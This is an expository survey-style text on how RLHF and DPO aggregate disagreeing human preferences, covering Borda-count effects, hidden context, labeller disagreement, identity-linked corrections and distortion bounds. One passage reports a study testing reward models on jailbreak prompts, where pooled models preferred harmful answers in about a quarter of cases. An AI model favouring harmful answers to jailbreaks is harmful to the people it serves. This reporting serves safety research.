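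Suppose the first two answers are equally common in the dataset. DPO ranks the second above the first if the third answer makes up 2% of the alternatives, but reverses that order if it makes up 4%. The order changes at about 3.7%, where the two are almost tied, so the reversal barely changes the policy. But when all three answers are equally common, DPO gives the first a reward about 0.07 higher than the second's, even though the first answer's average reward is 0.5 lower.

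The third answer can reverse DPO's ranking of the first two even if it is nobody's favourite. In a variant where both types of user give it a reward of 2, it has the lowest average of the three. With only the first two answers in the data, DPO ranks the second higher. Adding the third in equal numbers gives the first a Borda count of 0.62 and the second 0.55, so DPO ranks the first higher.

More labels wouldn't help, because these calculations already use exact preference shares. A more flexible policy wouldn't help either. The policy in Gopalan and colleagues' example was too limited, but this one can give the three answers any probabilities.

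The outcome also depends on how reliably people choose. If the same users chose less consistently, as though every reward gap were half as large, DPO would rank the second answer first even with all three equally common. The policy that is best for the average reward would keep the same order in all these cases.

Developers set the mix of alternatives when they decide which models will write the answers. The Olmo 3 team, for example, added answers from weaker models. Even without such a decision, models tend to write many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that ten paraphrases of one answer can count as ten alternatives, although they give users only one real option. Procaccia and colleagues proved that ordinary Bradley–Terry training is sensitive to such near-copies. They proposed giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, which would require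 developers to decide how to measure closeness.

The Borda result applies only indirectly to most preference datasets, because they contain just two answers to each prompt. So an answer's score depends partly on comparisons from other prompts that the network treats as similar, and we can't tell from the theory which prompts those are.

### Survey answers from three political groups

To see whether real opinions could produce these effects, Shirali and colleagues used 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They treated Republicans, Democrats and respondents with neither leaning as three user types.

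For one question, 5,101 people were asked how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When every option appeared equally often as an alternative, the Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was the second or third choice of each group. The average reward ranked "not at all likely" first, which was the top choice of Republicans and the second choice of the group with no leaning. A moderate change in how often each option appeared as an alternative changed the Borda count's winner.

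The researchers checked 1,519 questions to see whether changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking while every option stayed in the data. It could for 306 questions (20%), and for 136 of those the top option could change. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the alternatives from some options to others was enough. On a question with four options, that could mean raising one option's share of the alternatives from 25% to 48%. This is a large shift, but a developer could easily cause it by replacing one of the models that write the answers.

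No respondent compared two options, so the analysis rests on several assumptions. The researchers inferred rewards from how often each group picked each option. If 60% of a group chose one option and 20% chose another, the reward gap was the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. They then used the Bradley–Terry model to predict how the group's members would choose between the two. This treats a group's answers as random draws from one shared set of rewards. On this assumption, a Republican who said he would never buy an electric car had some chance of saying the opposite. More likely, members of each group have settled views that differ, and the analysis can't capture those differences.

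Survey options also describe the person choosing them, whereas the answers in a preference pair are alternative responses to show the user. The 20% is the share of rankings that could change, however narrowly, not the share that are wrong. Shirali and colleagues report that the Borda count and the average reward agreed on most questions, and suggest this is because the groups often gave similar answers.

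### An explicit reward model has the same fault

RLHF would produce the same policy as DPO here, because an explicit reward model trained on the summaries would also learn rewards of 0, 0.013 and 0. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that DPO changes where the reward is stored but adds no theory of whose preferences count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found the problem in explicit reward models trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. Labellers had instructions to pick the more helpful answer for half of the pairs and the more harmless one for the other half. The reward model's input doesn't include which instruction applied to a pair, so the instruction is hidden context. The researchers tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

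| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful pairs only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless pairs only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A person could follow both instructions by helping with ordinary requests and refusing dangerous ones. But with the pooled model, helpfulness outweighed harm in a quarter of the jailbreaks. The researchers then trained a model to output a range of possible scores for each answer, which shows where the labels conflict. Ranking answers by the bottom of that range reduced that share to 13.4% and was 66.2% accurate on helpfulness.

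Shirali and colleagues compared an explicit reward model with DPO's implicit reward. They took about 160,000 pairs from the same dataset and replaced the labels with simulated choices by three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the pooled labels. The explicit reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of new pairs, and DPO's implicit reward agreed with it on 67.4%.

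Pooling doesn't explain the difference between those two figures. Each rose by only about 4 points when the researchers used labels on which all three types agreed, so most of DPO's shortfall must have another cause. One possible cause is that they used a uniform reference policy, which gives every answer the same probability. DPO's implicit reward then includes any existing bias in the language model towards some answers, whatever the labellers chose.

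### How often labellers disagree

The examples so far use invented or inferred rewards. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied real labels from two datasets that kept each labeller's choice. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four labellers each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. After setting aside pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found that labellers disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% and 15% of pairs respectively, at least one labeller on each side thought their choice was significantly better.

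Noise could account for some of this disagreement, so the content of the disputed answers provides stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues read samples of these answers and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories, with some pairs falling into several. Length was the most common, a factor in 38% of the disputes they analysed in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting was a factor in 20% and 32%, and unclear prompts in 20% and 22%. Mistakes in the answers, which a labeller might overlook, were a factor in only 14% and 24%.

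The researchers inferred these causes from the text rather than asking the labellers, and they agreed only moderately with one another. Still, the labellers' disagreements seem to be more than noise around a shared standard. The summaries example also seems realistic, since length was the most frequent cause of disagreement.

Ideally, a reward model would give two answers similar scores when people are divided about them, but Zhang and colleagues found that theirs didn't. They trained one model to predict helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale. Its scores differed by an average of 1.57 for pairs on which labellers agreed and 1.22 for pairs on which they disagreed. When labellers strongly favoured opposite answers, the average gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for pairs with agreement than to the 0.86 for pairs that most labellers called a tie. The researchers had trained that model on combined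 labels, but they report that training on every individual label didn't solve the problem.

Combining labels by majority vote, as is common, can make a narrow result look unanimous. With enough labellers per pair, the medium summary would win every vote with its 50.3% majority. As we saw with unanimous comparisons, DPO's best policy would then write only medium summaries at any β. Halpern and colleagues note that majority labels also change the voting rule. Answers are then ranked by how many head-to-head votes they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule.

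Researchers need several choices from the same person to find out whether that person's tastes are consistent. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) provides them, with ratings by 1,500 people from many countries, including samples that match the populations of Britain and the United States. A pseudonymous identifier links each rating to a profile of the rater. The dataset concentrates on controversial and value-laden subjects, so people probably disagree more often in it than they do about everyday requests.

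### Whether the average is the right goal

So far we have treated the average reward as the standard that DPO fails to meet. Shirali and colleagues defend that choice. Comparisons can't reveal what constant is added to each user type's rewards, so a rule for combining rewards should give the same ranking whatever these constants are. They prove that the combined reward must then be a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant. Weighting each person equally gives the average.

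The theorem rules out some attractive alternatives, including the Nash rule, which multiplies people's rewards together, and the max-min rule, which picks the answer that is best for whoever likes it least. In the summaries example, the max-min rule picks medium, because everyone gets at least 1. If we subtract 5 from type A's rewards, they become −5, −4 and −1. Type A would still make the same choices, but the lowest rewards are now −5 for short, −4 for medium and −1 for long, so the rule picks long.

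The proof assumes that the rule is continuous or monotonic, and that there are enough possible answers for rewards to take any value within some range. It also assumes that the combined reward of an answer depends only on people's rewards for that answer. The theorem doesn't apply to the Borda count, which also depends on the other answers, but that dependence makes the Borda count sensitive to the mix of alternatives. The requirement determines only how answers are ranked. The exponential of the average would rank them the same way as the average itself, but a policy trained on it would behave differently at the same β.

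The more serious objection is that the theorem is about what we can learn from comparisons, which may differ from what is fair. With extra information, such as how badly getting no answer would affect each person, we could fix the missing constants and the max-min rule would make sense again. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Both answers average 2, but the Nash rule ranks the equal outcome higher.

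The same consideration makes DPO's choice of summary easier to defend. If we take the rewards in the example at face value, a policy that writes short summaries half the time and long ones the other half gives types A and B an average reward of 2 and type C nothing, while a policy that writes medium summaries gives everyone 1. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of medium summaries "mediocrity promotion", but some people would call it a fair compromise. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and that critics think this makes the results bland.

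How much weight to give strong feelings depends on the case. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, 90% of users slightly prefer one answer, by 0.5, while the other 10% find it offensive and rate it 10.5 below the alternative. DPO favours the offensive answer because it wins 56% of comparisons, and it would still win 56% if the minority hated it even more. The average reward favours the inoffensive answer, and most of us would probably agree with that choice. But if 10% of users passionately wanted an answer that the other 90% mildly disliked, the average reward would favour the answer the 10% wanted. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

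Even when we want strong feelings to count for more, the rewards may not measure them. In the Bradley–Terry model, a larger reward gap means a more consistent choice. Suppose two labellers care equally about length, but one works carefully and picks her favourite 95% of the time, while the other hurries and picks his 73% of the time. Their reward gaps are about 3 and 1, so the average gives the careful labeller about three times as much influence. The theorem doesn't address this problem, because it covers only constants added to people's rewards and takes the scale of those rewards as given.

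Shirali and colleagues present the average as a natural default. But they say that policymakers might want to give more weight to disadvantaged people, and they doubt that people have a reward function at all in some settings. They also advise against treating any trained policy as showing what a population wants, even when the average is the right goal and the method estimates it correctly.

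## What can be recovered when annotators are identified

Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons are not enough to find the single policy with the highest average reward. They then show what DPO could do with two choices from the same labeller, or with a choice from every user type on every pair.

### Same comparisons, opposite averages

Suppose two populations choose between answers X and Y. In the first, everyone has the same rewards and picks X 55% of the time. In the second, three quarters of users pick X 73% of the time, and the other quarter nearly always pick Y.

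| Population | Users | Chance of picking X | Reward gap (X minus Y) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Everyone | 55% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Second | Three quarters | 73% | 0.99 | −0.40 |
| | One quarter | 1% | −4.60 | |

The second population also picks X 55% of the time overall, since 0.75 × 73% + 0.25 × 1% = 55%. By average reward, X is better for the first population and Y is better for the second, but their anonymous datasets would look the same. A method that uses only these datasets has to treat both populations alike, so it can't pick the better option more than half the time for both. Collecting more labels would only make the estimate of 55% more precise.

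Shirali and colleagues extend this to any number of answers and any continuous model of choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proved a version for people who always pick the answer they prefer, and Procaccia and colleagues one for the Bradley–Terry model. One of the new proofs adds indifferent users to a population. If everyone prefers X by a reward gap of 1, X wins 73% of the time. Multiplying everyone's rewards by 100 and adding indifferent users until the original ones make up 1% of the total keeps the average gap at 1, but X then wins only 50.5% of the time. Any ranking by average reward can produce nearly even comparisons in this way, so no method is guaranteed to beat guessing with a number of labels that depends only on the average rewards.

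*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that in anonymous RLHF, the training data can affect the deployed model's impact only through how often labellers choose each answer to each query. Two populations of labellers with the same choice frequencies therefore lead to the same impact.

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) calculate each user's influence when rewards are linear in an answer's features and the differences between answers follow a normal distribution. Under these assumptions, ordinary reward training recovers, up to scale, an average of users' preferences weighted by the average variance of each user's choices. A choice that splits 73 to 27 has a variance of 0.197, and one that splits 99 to 1 has a variance of 0.0099. Users with strong preferences therefore count for much less than users who are nearly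 indifferent.

Halpern and colleagues note that a policy trained on comparisons can still come close to the highest average reward, even though nobody can identify the best answer for certain.

### Two choices from the same person

The two populations differ in how consistently one person chooses. If a random user from the first population compares X and Y twice, and the two choices are independent, the probability that she picks X both times is 0.55², or 30%. In the second population it is 40%, because most users who pick X the first time are in the group that usually picks it. To measure this, developers only need to know which labels came from the same person, as in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, and don't need the person's name.

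Shirali and colleagues use such links to correct DPO. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average reward gap between two answers and $V$ the variance of that gap across users. A Taylor expansion of the logistic function around the average gap gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V$$

Ordinary DPO keeps only the first term. The second derivative $\sigma''$ has the opposite sign to the gap, so the extra term usually moves the prediction towards 50%, as disagreement does.

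To train a policy, they replace the average gap with the implicit reward gap, $h = \hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)$. The predicted chance of choosing $y_1$ is then

$$\sigma(h) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V$$

The policy is trained to maximise the likelihood of the recorded choices under this prediction. α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0 the method is ordinary DPO, and the derivation implies α = 1.

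The variance comes from linked labels. Let $J_1$ be the chance that one person picks $y_1$ both times, and $J_2$ the chance that she picks $y_1$ the first time and $y_2$ the second. Then

$$V \approx \frac{J_1 - (J_1 + J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}$$

The numerator is the variance of users' choice probabilities, and the denominator converts it into a variance of reward gaps. In practice, $h$ again replaces $\bar\Delta$. No one has to label the same pair twice, because a separate model is trained on linked choices about different pairs and then evaluated with the same pair in both positions. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well that model generalises.

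Even this approximate correction requires knowing which comparisons came from the same annotator. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method that minimises a sum of losses over individual anonymous comparisons can estimate the variance correctly in general, however much data it uses.

### Where the approximation is loose

Both formulas are accurate when users' gaps are close to the average and become less accurate as disagreement grows. In the earlier example with three summaries, the average user's reward for the medium summary is 0.33 lower than for the long one, but the medium summary wins 50.3% of the time. The table shows what each formula predicts from the true average gap.

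| Formula | Variance used | Predicted wins for medium |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 41.7% |
| Correction with estimated variance | 1.76 | 45.3% |
| Correction with true variance | 3.56 | 48.9% |

The correction removes most of the error if we know the true variance. But the formula for estimating the variance from linked labels gives only half the true value here, even with unlimited data.

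The error is only 1.4 percentage points, but it puts the prediction on the wrong side of 50%. With α at 1 and a variance of 3.56, the corrected formula predicts a majority for the medium summary only if that summary has a higher implicit reward than the long one. To match the observed 50.3%, training would have to give the medium summary a reward about 0.11 above the other two. Ordinary DPO put it 0.013 above them, so the correction increases the error in this example.

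The correction can reverse a majority only when α times the variance is greater than 4. Raising α to 2 passes that threshold here, but the observed choices then no longer determine a single reward for the medium summary. The formula fits them exactly whether that reward is 0.02 below the others, 1.6 below them or 1.6 above them.

Shirali and colleagues had better results in their simulation with 40 answers in a circle. Ordinary DPO had favoured the middle answers, but with α at 1 the corrected policy favoured those near the two outer groups' favourites, which have a higher average reward. Larger values of α strengthened the effect. Shirali and colleagues did not test this correction on a language model.

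### Why unanimous choices reveal the average

Suppose there are $m$ equally common user types, and one person of each type labels every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO can then recover exactly the best policy for the average reward by using only the pairs on which all $m$ people agree.

This works because of the shape of the logistic function. For a user with reward gap $\Delta_u$, the odds of picking $y_1$ are $e^{\Delta_u}$. If people choose independently, the odds that everyone picks $y_1$ rather than everyone picking $y_2$ are the product of these odds, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

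$$P(\text{all pick } y_1 \mid \text{all agree}) = \frac{\prod_u \sigma(\Delta_u)}{\prod_u \sigma(\Delta_u) + \prod_u \sigma(-\Delta_u)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big) = \sigma(m\bar\Delta)$$

Unanimous choices therefore follow a Bradley–Terry model whose gap is $m$ times the average. The new loss for a unanimous pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(m\,(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l))\big)$$

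and the loss for every other pair is zero. With one user type, it is the ordinary DPO loss.

In the summaries example, all three types agree on the medium summary over the long one 2.5% of the time, and on the long one 6.9% of the time. The long summary wins 73.1% of these unanimous comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. Dividing by three gives 0.33, the true average gap, so DPO now ranks the medium summary last.

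The drawback is that 90.6% of the comparisons between medium and long summaries have no effect on training. Types A and B have strong opposite preferences between short and long summaries, so the three types agree on only 1.8% of the comparisons between those two lengths. Agreement becomes rarer with more types. If ten types each independently have a 60% chance of picking a particular answer, they all agree in about 0.6% of cases.

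The loss also depends heavily on people's least typical choices. Everyone can agree on the medium summary over the long one only when a type A user chooses against a strong preference, which happens 4.7% of the time. If type A users also clicked at random on 5% of comparisons, that figure would rise to 7.0%, and the estimated average gap would shrink from 0.33 to 0.20. Differences within a type cause a similar error. If type A consisted of two groups with different rewards, its choices would again be a mixture that the Bradley–Terry model can't describe.

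### Why a direct loss has to discard disagreement

It seems wasteful to ignore a comparison because one person in ten disagreed. Shirali and colleagues prove that no better loss of this kind exists if:

- there are at least four user types, all equally common, and each follows the Bradley–Terry model
- the dataset contains one choice from every type on every pair
- the loss for each pair depends on the prompt and answers only through the policy's and reference model's probabilities
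- the loss is consistent, which means that with enough data its minimum is the best policy for the average reward, whatever the types' rewards are.

Any loss that meets these conditions can train the policy only on pairs where all annotators agree. This includes the second consistent loss that the paper gives.

The proof considers populations in which almost every comparison produces some disagreement. Suppose three of four types have firm preferences that cancel out when averaged, and the fourth is undecided. The average reward gap then depends only on the fourth type's choices. Any loss that learns from disagreement and gets this case right must respond in one particular way when an annotator of the fourth type changes her choice.

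Now suppose two types have firm and opposite preferences, and the other two are undecided. Almost every comparison still contains a disagreement, but the average depends on both undecided types. The responses that were right with one undecided type give the wrong average with two, unless they are all zero. This argument needs two firm types and two undecided ones. The theorem leaves open what is possible with two or three types, including in the summaries example, which has three.

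The abstract published at NeurIPS 2025 describes the result as a tension between consistency and sample efficiency. Shirali and colleagues see two ways to use the discarded data. One is the variance correction, which gives up consistency. The other is to learn separate rewards first instead of training the policy directly on people's choices.

### The test on Llama 3 8B

The researchers tested the unanimity loss on a language model using the same Helpful and Harmless data, which three types of simulated user had labelled by length. The table shows how often each trained reward ranked the two answers in a pair in the same order as the average reward, across about 17,000 new pairs.

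| Reward | Ordinary loss, one random user per pair | New loss, unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| DPO's implicit reward | 67.4% | 71.7% |

Both kinds of reward improved by 4.3 percentage points, averaged over five random seeds. The new loss had higher reported accuracy for every seed, but DPO's results varied widely, from 66.6% to 75.2%.

The explicit reward is about 22 points more accurate than DPO's implicit reward, roughly five times the gain from handling disagreement. An explicit reward model that ignored user types was still 18 points more accurate than a DPO model trained to account for them. A developer in this position should first find out why the implicit reward is so inaccurate.

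The experiment also avoids the main drawback of the new loss. For each pair, the researchers redrew the three simulated choices until all of them agreed, so they kept every pair and had as many training examples as in the pooled run. Redrawing is easy with simulated users, but with real ones a developer would have to ask repeatedly or throw most pairs away. For a pair like the medium and long summaries, reaching agreement would take about 11 rounds on average, or 32 choices, compared with one choice per pair in the pooled data. The researchers did not give the ordinary loss an equal number of choices, so part of the gain may come from the extra choices.

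Length is also an unusually simple preference. The rewards in this experiment depend only on the number of tokens in the prompt and answer, and all members of a type have exactly the same reward function. Real users disagree about content and tone as well. A developer would also first have to decide which types exist and who belongs to each.

### Learning each type's reward first

Shirali and colleagues suggest a more practical method for developers who can learn the types' rewards separately:

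1. Train a reward model for each user type on that type's comparisons.
2. Average the models' scores for each answer, weighted by how common each type is.
3. Relabel the preference pairs using the average reward.
4. Train one policy on the new labels with DPO.

The method needs only one labeller of known type for each comparison, and it no longer has to discard disagreements between types. It is consistent because it averages the rewards before applying the logistic function. It doesn't contradict the theorem, since the policy no longer learns directly from people's choices.

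In the summaries example, the reward models would learn a medium-minus-long gap of −3 for type A and 1 for each of types B and C. The average gap is −0.33, so developers should mark the medium summary as preferred in 41.7% of the relabelled comparisons. DPO would then recover the right gap. If developers instead always marked the answer with the higher average reward as preferred, the order would still be right, but the labels would be unanimous, so DPO would again have no finite best gap.

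The method requires training and storing a model for each type, and small groups may not provide enough comparisons to train one well. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) address this shortage by learning one set of features for all users. Each person's reward is the inner product of those features with a short vector of her own. Everyone's comparisons help to train the features, so each person has to provide only enough data to estimate her vector. Park and colleagues prove guarantees for this approach when people's vectors are varied enough to cover every direction in the feature space. They then combine the individual rewards, by simple averaging or by other rules, to train a single model.

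Averaging rewards also gives labellers a reason to exaggerate. If type A users always picked the long summary, their fitted reward gap would grow without limit and could outweigh everyone else's. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* finds a similar incentive in anonymous RLHF. In the setting it analyses, a labeller always benefits from reporting a stronger preference, so there is no best report. Park and colleagues propose a system of costs that makes honest reporting the best strategy. Labellers give a probability for each answer instead of picking one, which also lets them express how strongly they feel.

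A developer who doesn't know the types may be able to infer them, but *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) finds that this requires rankings of at least three answers.

### Recovering the average without identities

Later work studies when anonymous data is enough. Aouad and colleagues show that the majority prefers whichever of two answers has the higher average reward if people's rewards are distributed symmetrically around the average. This means that for every group whose rewards differ from the average, there is an equally common group whose rewards differ by the same amount in the opposite direction. A standard family of economic models, in which preferences follow a normal distribution, meets this condition.

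The sign estimator fits a reward that predicts as many individual choices as possible. It penalises every wrong prediction equally, whatever the size of the reward gap, so it learns which answer most people prefer but not how large that majority is. If rewards are linear, it recovers the average reward up to a positive scale factor, which developers can offset by adjusting β. Its error falls with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as much data.

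The symmetry condition does not hold for the populations that cause the most trouble. In the example at the start of this section, a quarter of users strongly prefer Y and nobody has an equally strong preference for X, so the sign estimator would wrongly pick X for the second population. It would also rank the medium summary first. But the estimator may help when preferences are only roughly symmetric. Aouad and colleagues tested it on simulated users modelled on real people, without making their preferences symmetric. Disagreement with the population's average preferences fell from 12% with ordinary reward training to 8% with the sign estimator.

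Response times offer another way to measure strong preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from psychology in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two answers until it reaches a threshold, $a$, in favour of one. The evidence drifts towards the better answer at a rate equal to the reward gap, $v$. The chance of choosing the first answer is $\sigma(2av)$, which is the Bradley–Terry model when $a$ is one half. Larger gaps also lead to faster decisions, so in the second population, the quarter who strongly prefer Y would on average decide in less than half the time the others take.

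The average gap can then be estimated from one timed choice per person:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, w_a(t_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if person $i$ picks the first answer and −1 if she picks the second, and $t_i$ is the time she takes. The weight $w_a$ is roughly $a/t$ for very quick choices, so these count the most. Echenique and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average for any mix of preferences if the threshold is known. They also show how to estimate an unknown threshold from the response times, but the bias in that estimate shrinks slowly. With their suggested settings, increasing the number of choices from a thousand to a million reduces the theoretical upper bound on the bias by a factor of less than three.

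This doesn't conflict with the impossibility result, which covers only the choices. But the method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a labeller who rushes would appear to have strong preferences, and one who reads carefully would appear nearly indifferent. The method also has to separate time spent reading long answers from time spent deciding.

The response-time method matched a version given the true threshold, both on synthetic data and on data from an existing experiment on choices between payments at different times. Using choices alone left an error that more data did not remove. Comparing two long chatbot answers is a different task from choosing between payments, and standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times.

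## How much average satisfaction a single policy can lose

Anonymous comparisons can't always reveal which policy has the highest average reward, but a method may still find one that is nearly as good. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) works out how much average satisfaction different methods can lose in the worst case.

They put each user's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and call them utilities. A user picks answer $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability

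$$\sigma\big(b\,(u(y_1) - u(y_2))\big)$$

where $b$ is the choice sharpness, or how reliably users pick the answer with the higher utility. With $b$ at 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, and an answer worth 0.2 over an answer worth 0 in 73%. Everyone has the same $b$, so the model leaves out differences between careful and careless labellers.

A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it learns, for whichever population makes this ratio largest:

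$$\text{distortion} = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\max_{\pi} \text{average utility of } \pi}{\text{average utility of the learned policy}}$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 2 means that for some population, a better policy would give users twice the average satisfaction. The method gets unlimited comparisons, so the ratio doesn't include losses from having too little data. If a KL limit applies, the best policy has to obey it too.

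### Why every method loses something

Suppose $b$ is 5 and a prompt has a hundred possible answers. For about a fifth of users, one special answer is worth 1 and every other answer is worth 0. For the remaining users, the special answer is worth 0 and every other answer is worth 0.1.

When users compare the special answer with an ordinary one, the minority picks the special answer 99.3% of the time and the majority picks it 38% of the time. If the minority makes up 19.9% of the population, the special answer is picked exactly 50% of the time overall. Users also split evenly between any two ordinary answers, so every pair in the dataset is a tie. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, but the data doesn't show which answer is special, so a method can do no better than chance at finding it and will nearly always pick an ordinary one.

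With more answers and a smaller utility for the majority, the unavoidable loss approaches

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

which is 2.53 at $b$ = 5. The formula compares two slopes of the logistic curve. For small gaps, the chance of choosing an answer rises by $b/4$ per unit of utility, or 1.25. A gap of one whole unit raises it by only 0.49, because the probability can't go above 1. Weak preferences can therefore have about 2.5 times as much influence per unit of utility as the strongest ones.

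| b | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lower bound on distortion for any method | Upper bound for RLHF and DPO without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The problem gets worse as users become more reliable, because they less often choose the answer they like less, and the frequency of those choices shows how strong a preference is. In classical voting theory, where voters always choose the option they prefer, the distortion of even the best randomised rules grows with the number of options, and the Borda count's distortion is infinite. When users' choices have Bradley–Terry noise, both distortions stay finite however many answers there are.

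The lower bound assumes that each user gives one comparison. With two or more, a method could identify the special answer by finding users who repeatedly pick the same one. However, the bound still holds for RLHF, DPO and any other method that avoids answers that lose every head-to-head majority vote, because a slight change to the example makes the special answer lose all of those votes. Extra comparisons from the same person therefore help only if a method uses the link between them, as the variance correction in the previous section does.

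### RLHF and DPO without a KL limit

Without a KL limit, RLHF gives all its probability to the answer with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most the square of the lower bound that applies to every method, so it grows no faster than $b^2$. They also construct populations for which the distortion is at least about $b$ when $b$ is large, roughly twice the unavoidable loss. The upper bound is squared because the proof compares the chosen answer with the best one through the other answers in the dataset, and has to allow for the curve of the logistic function once for each of those two answers.

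Particular cases can be much milder than these bounds. In the example with three summaries, the rewards ran from 0 to 4, which corresponds to utilities from 0 to 1 with $b$ = 4. DPO's choice, the medium summary, had an average utility of 0.25, against 0.33 for each of the other two. The best policy therefore has 1.33 times the average utility of DPO's choice, while the upper bound is 4.3.

Even the ratio of 1.33 depends on where we set zero on the reward scale, which we can't learn from comparisons. If we added 4 to every reward in that example, the ratio would fall to 1.07.

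Gölz and colleagues treat DPO as equivalent to RLHF, so the bounds cover both. They consider one prompt at a time and assume the policy can assign any probabilities to its answers. DPO's implicit reward can then match whatever an explicit reward model would learn from the same comparisons, and both methods arrive at the same policy. Without that assumption, DPO can do worse, as it did with the one-parameter policy. The bounds don't include this extra loss or errors in generalising from one prompt to another.

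### How a KL limit can make things worse

We might expect a KL limit to reduce the harm from a misleading reward. But it can also put the best answer out of reach and force a choice between answers that the reward ranks badly. Take three answers, with $b$ at 5:

| Answer | Utility for 97% of users | Utility for 3% of users | Average utility | Wins against Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.2% |
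| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | n/a |

Nearly everyone prefers Z to both X and Y. The majority likes X slightly more than Y, but this hardly affects how often either beats Z, because both nearly always lose. The minority's strong preference for Y has a larger effect, so Y beats Z more often than X does. In direct comparisons, though, X beats Y 71% of the time.

No single reward can fit all three of these win rates. If Z appears in the data at least 110 times as often as X or Y, the fit puts most weight on comparisons with Z and gives Y a higher reward than X. This does no harm if the policy can give Z. But suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between X and Y and almost never gives Z, and the KL limit is ln 2 (about 0.69), which is just enough to move all the probability to X or all of it to Y. If Z's starting probability is small enough, the policy cannot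 raise it noticeably within that limit.

RLHF then gives Y almost every time, for an average utility of 0.03, whereas X would have given 0.19, about 6.5 times as much. If $b$ is 10, X is worth 0.1 to the majority, and the minority is one user in 5,000, the ratio is about 500. Gölz and colleagues prove that such losses can grow exponentially with $b$.

The loss can be worse still if the way developers choose the two answers in a pair makes some pairs much more common than others. Suppose three equally common types of user have these utilities:

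| User type | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

All three answers have an average utility of 0.5. At $b$ = 5, the second beats the first 62% of the time, the third beats the second 62% of the time, and the first beats the third 62% of the time. Voting theorists call such a loop a Condorcet cycle. If developers often compare the first with the second and the second with the third, but rarely the third with the first, the fitted rewards are about 0, 0.48 and 0.96. The third answer then gets a much higher reward than the first, although their average utilities are equal and most people prefer the first.

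Errors like this can add up along a chain of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that when developers don't draw the two answers in a pair independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any $b$. They point out that the website Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting the same Bradley–Terry model and shows new and highly ranked models more often. Its top model may therefore not be the most useful to its visitors on average.

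### When the data come from the reference model

The exponential loss in the example depends on Z being very common in the data and almost absent from the reference model's answers. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens to RLHF when the data and the reference model's answers have the same distribution. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answer this in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) for a version of RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps the learned rewards within fixed limits.

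*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that in a representative range of KL penalties, RLHF's distortion is of order $b \times B$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $B$ is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the data and its probability under the reference model. If an answer can be up to a thousand times as common in one as in the other, $B$ is 6.9. At a million times, it is only 13.8. When the two distributions match, distortion is of order $b$, which is within a constant factor of the best any method can do. The paper concludes that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users disagree, and that the loss from a mismatch between the distributions is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

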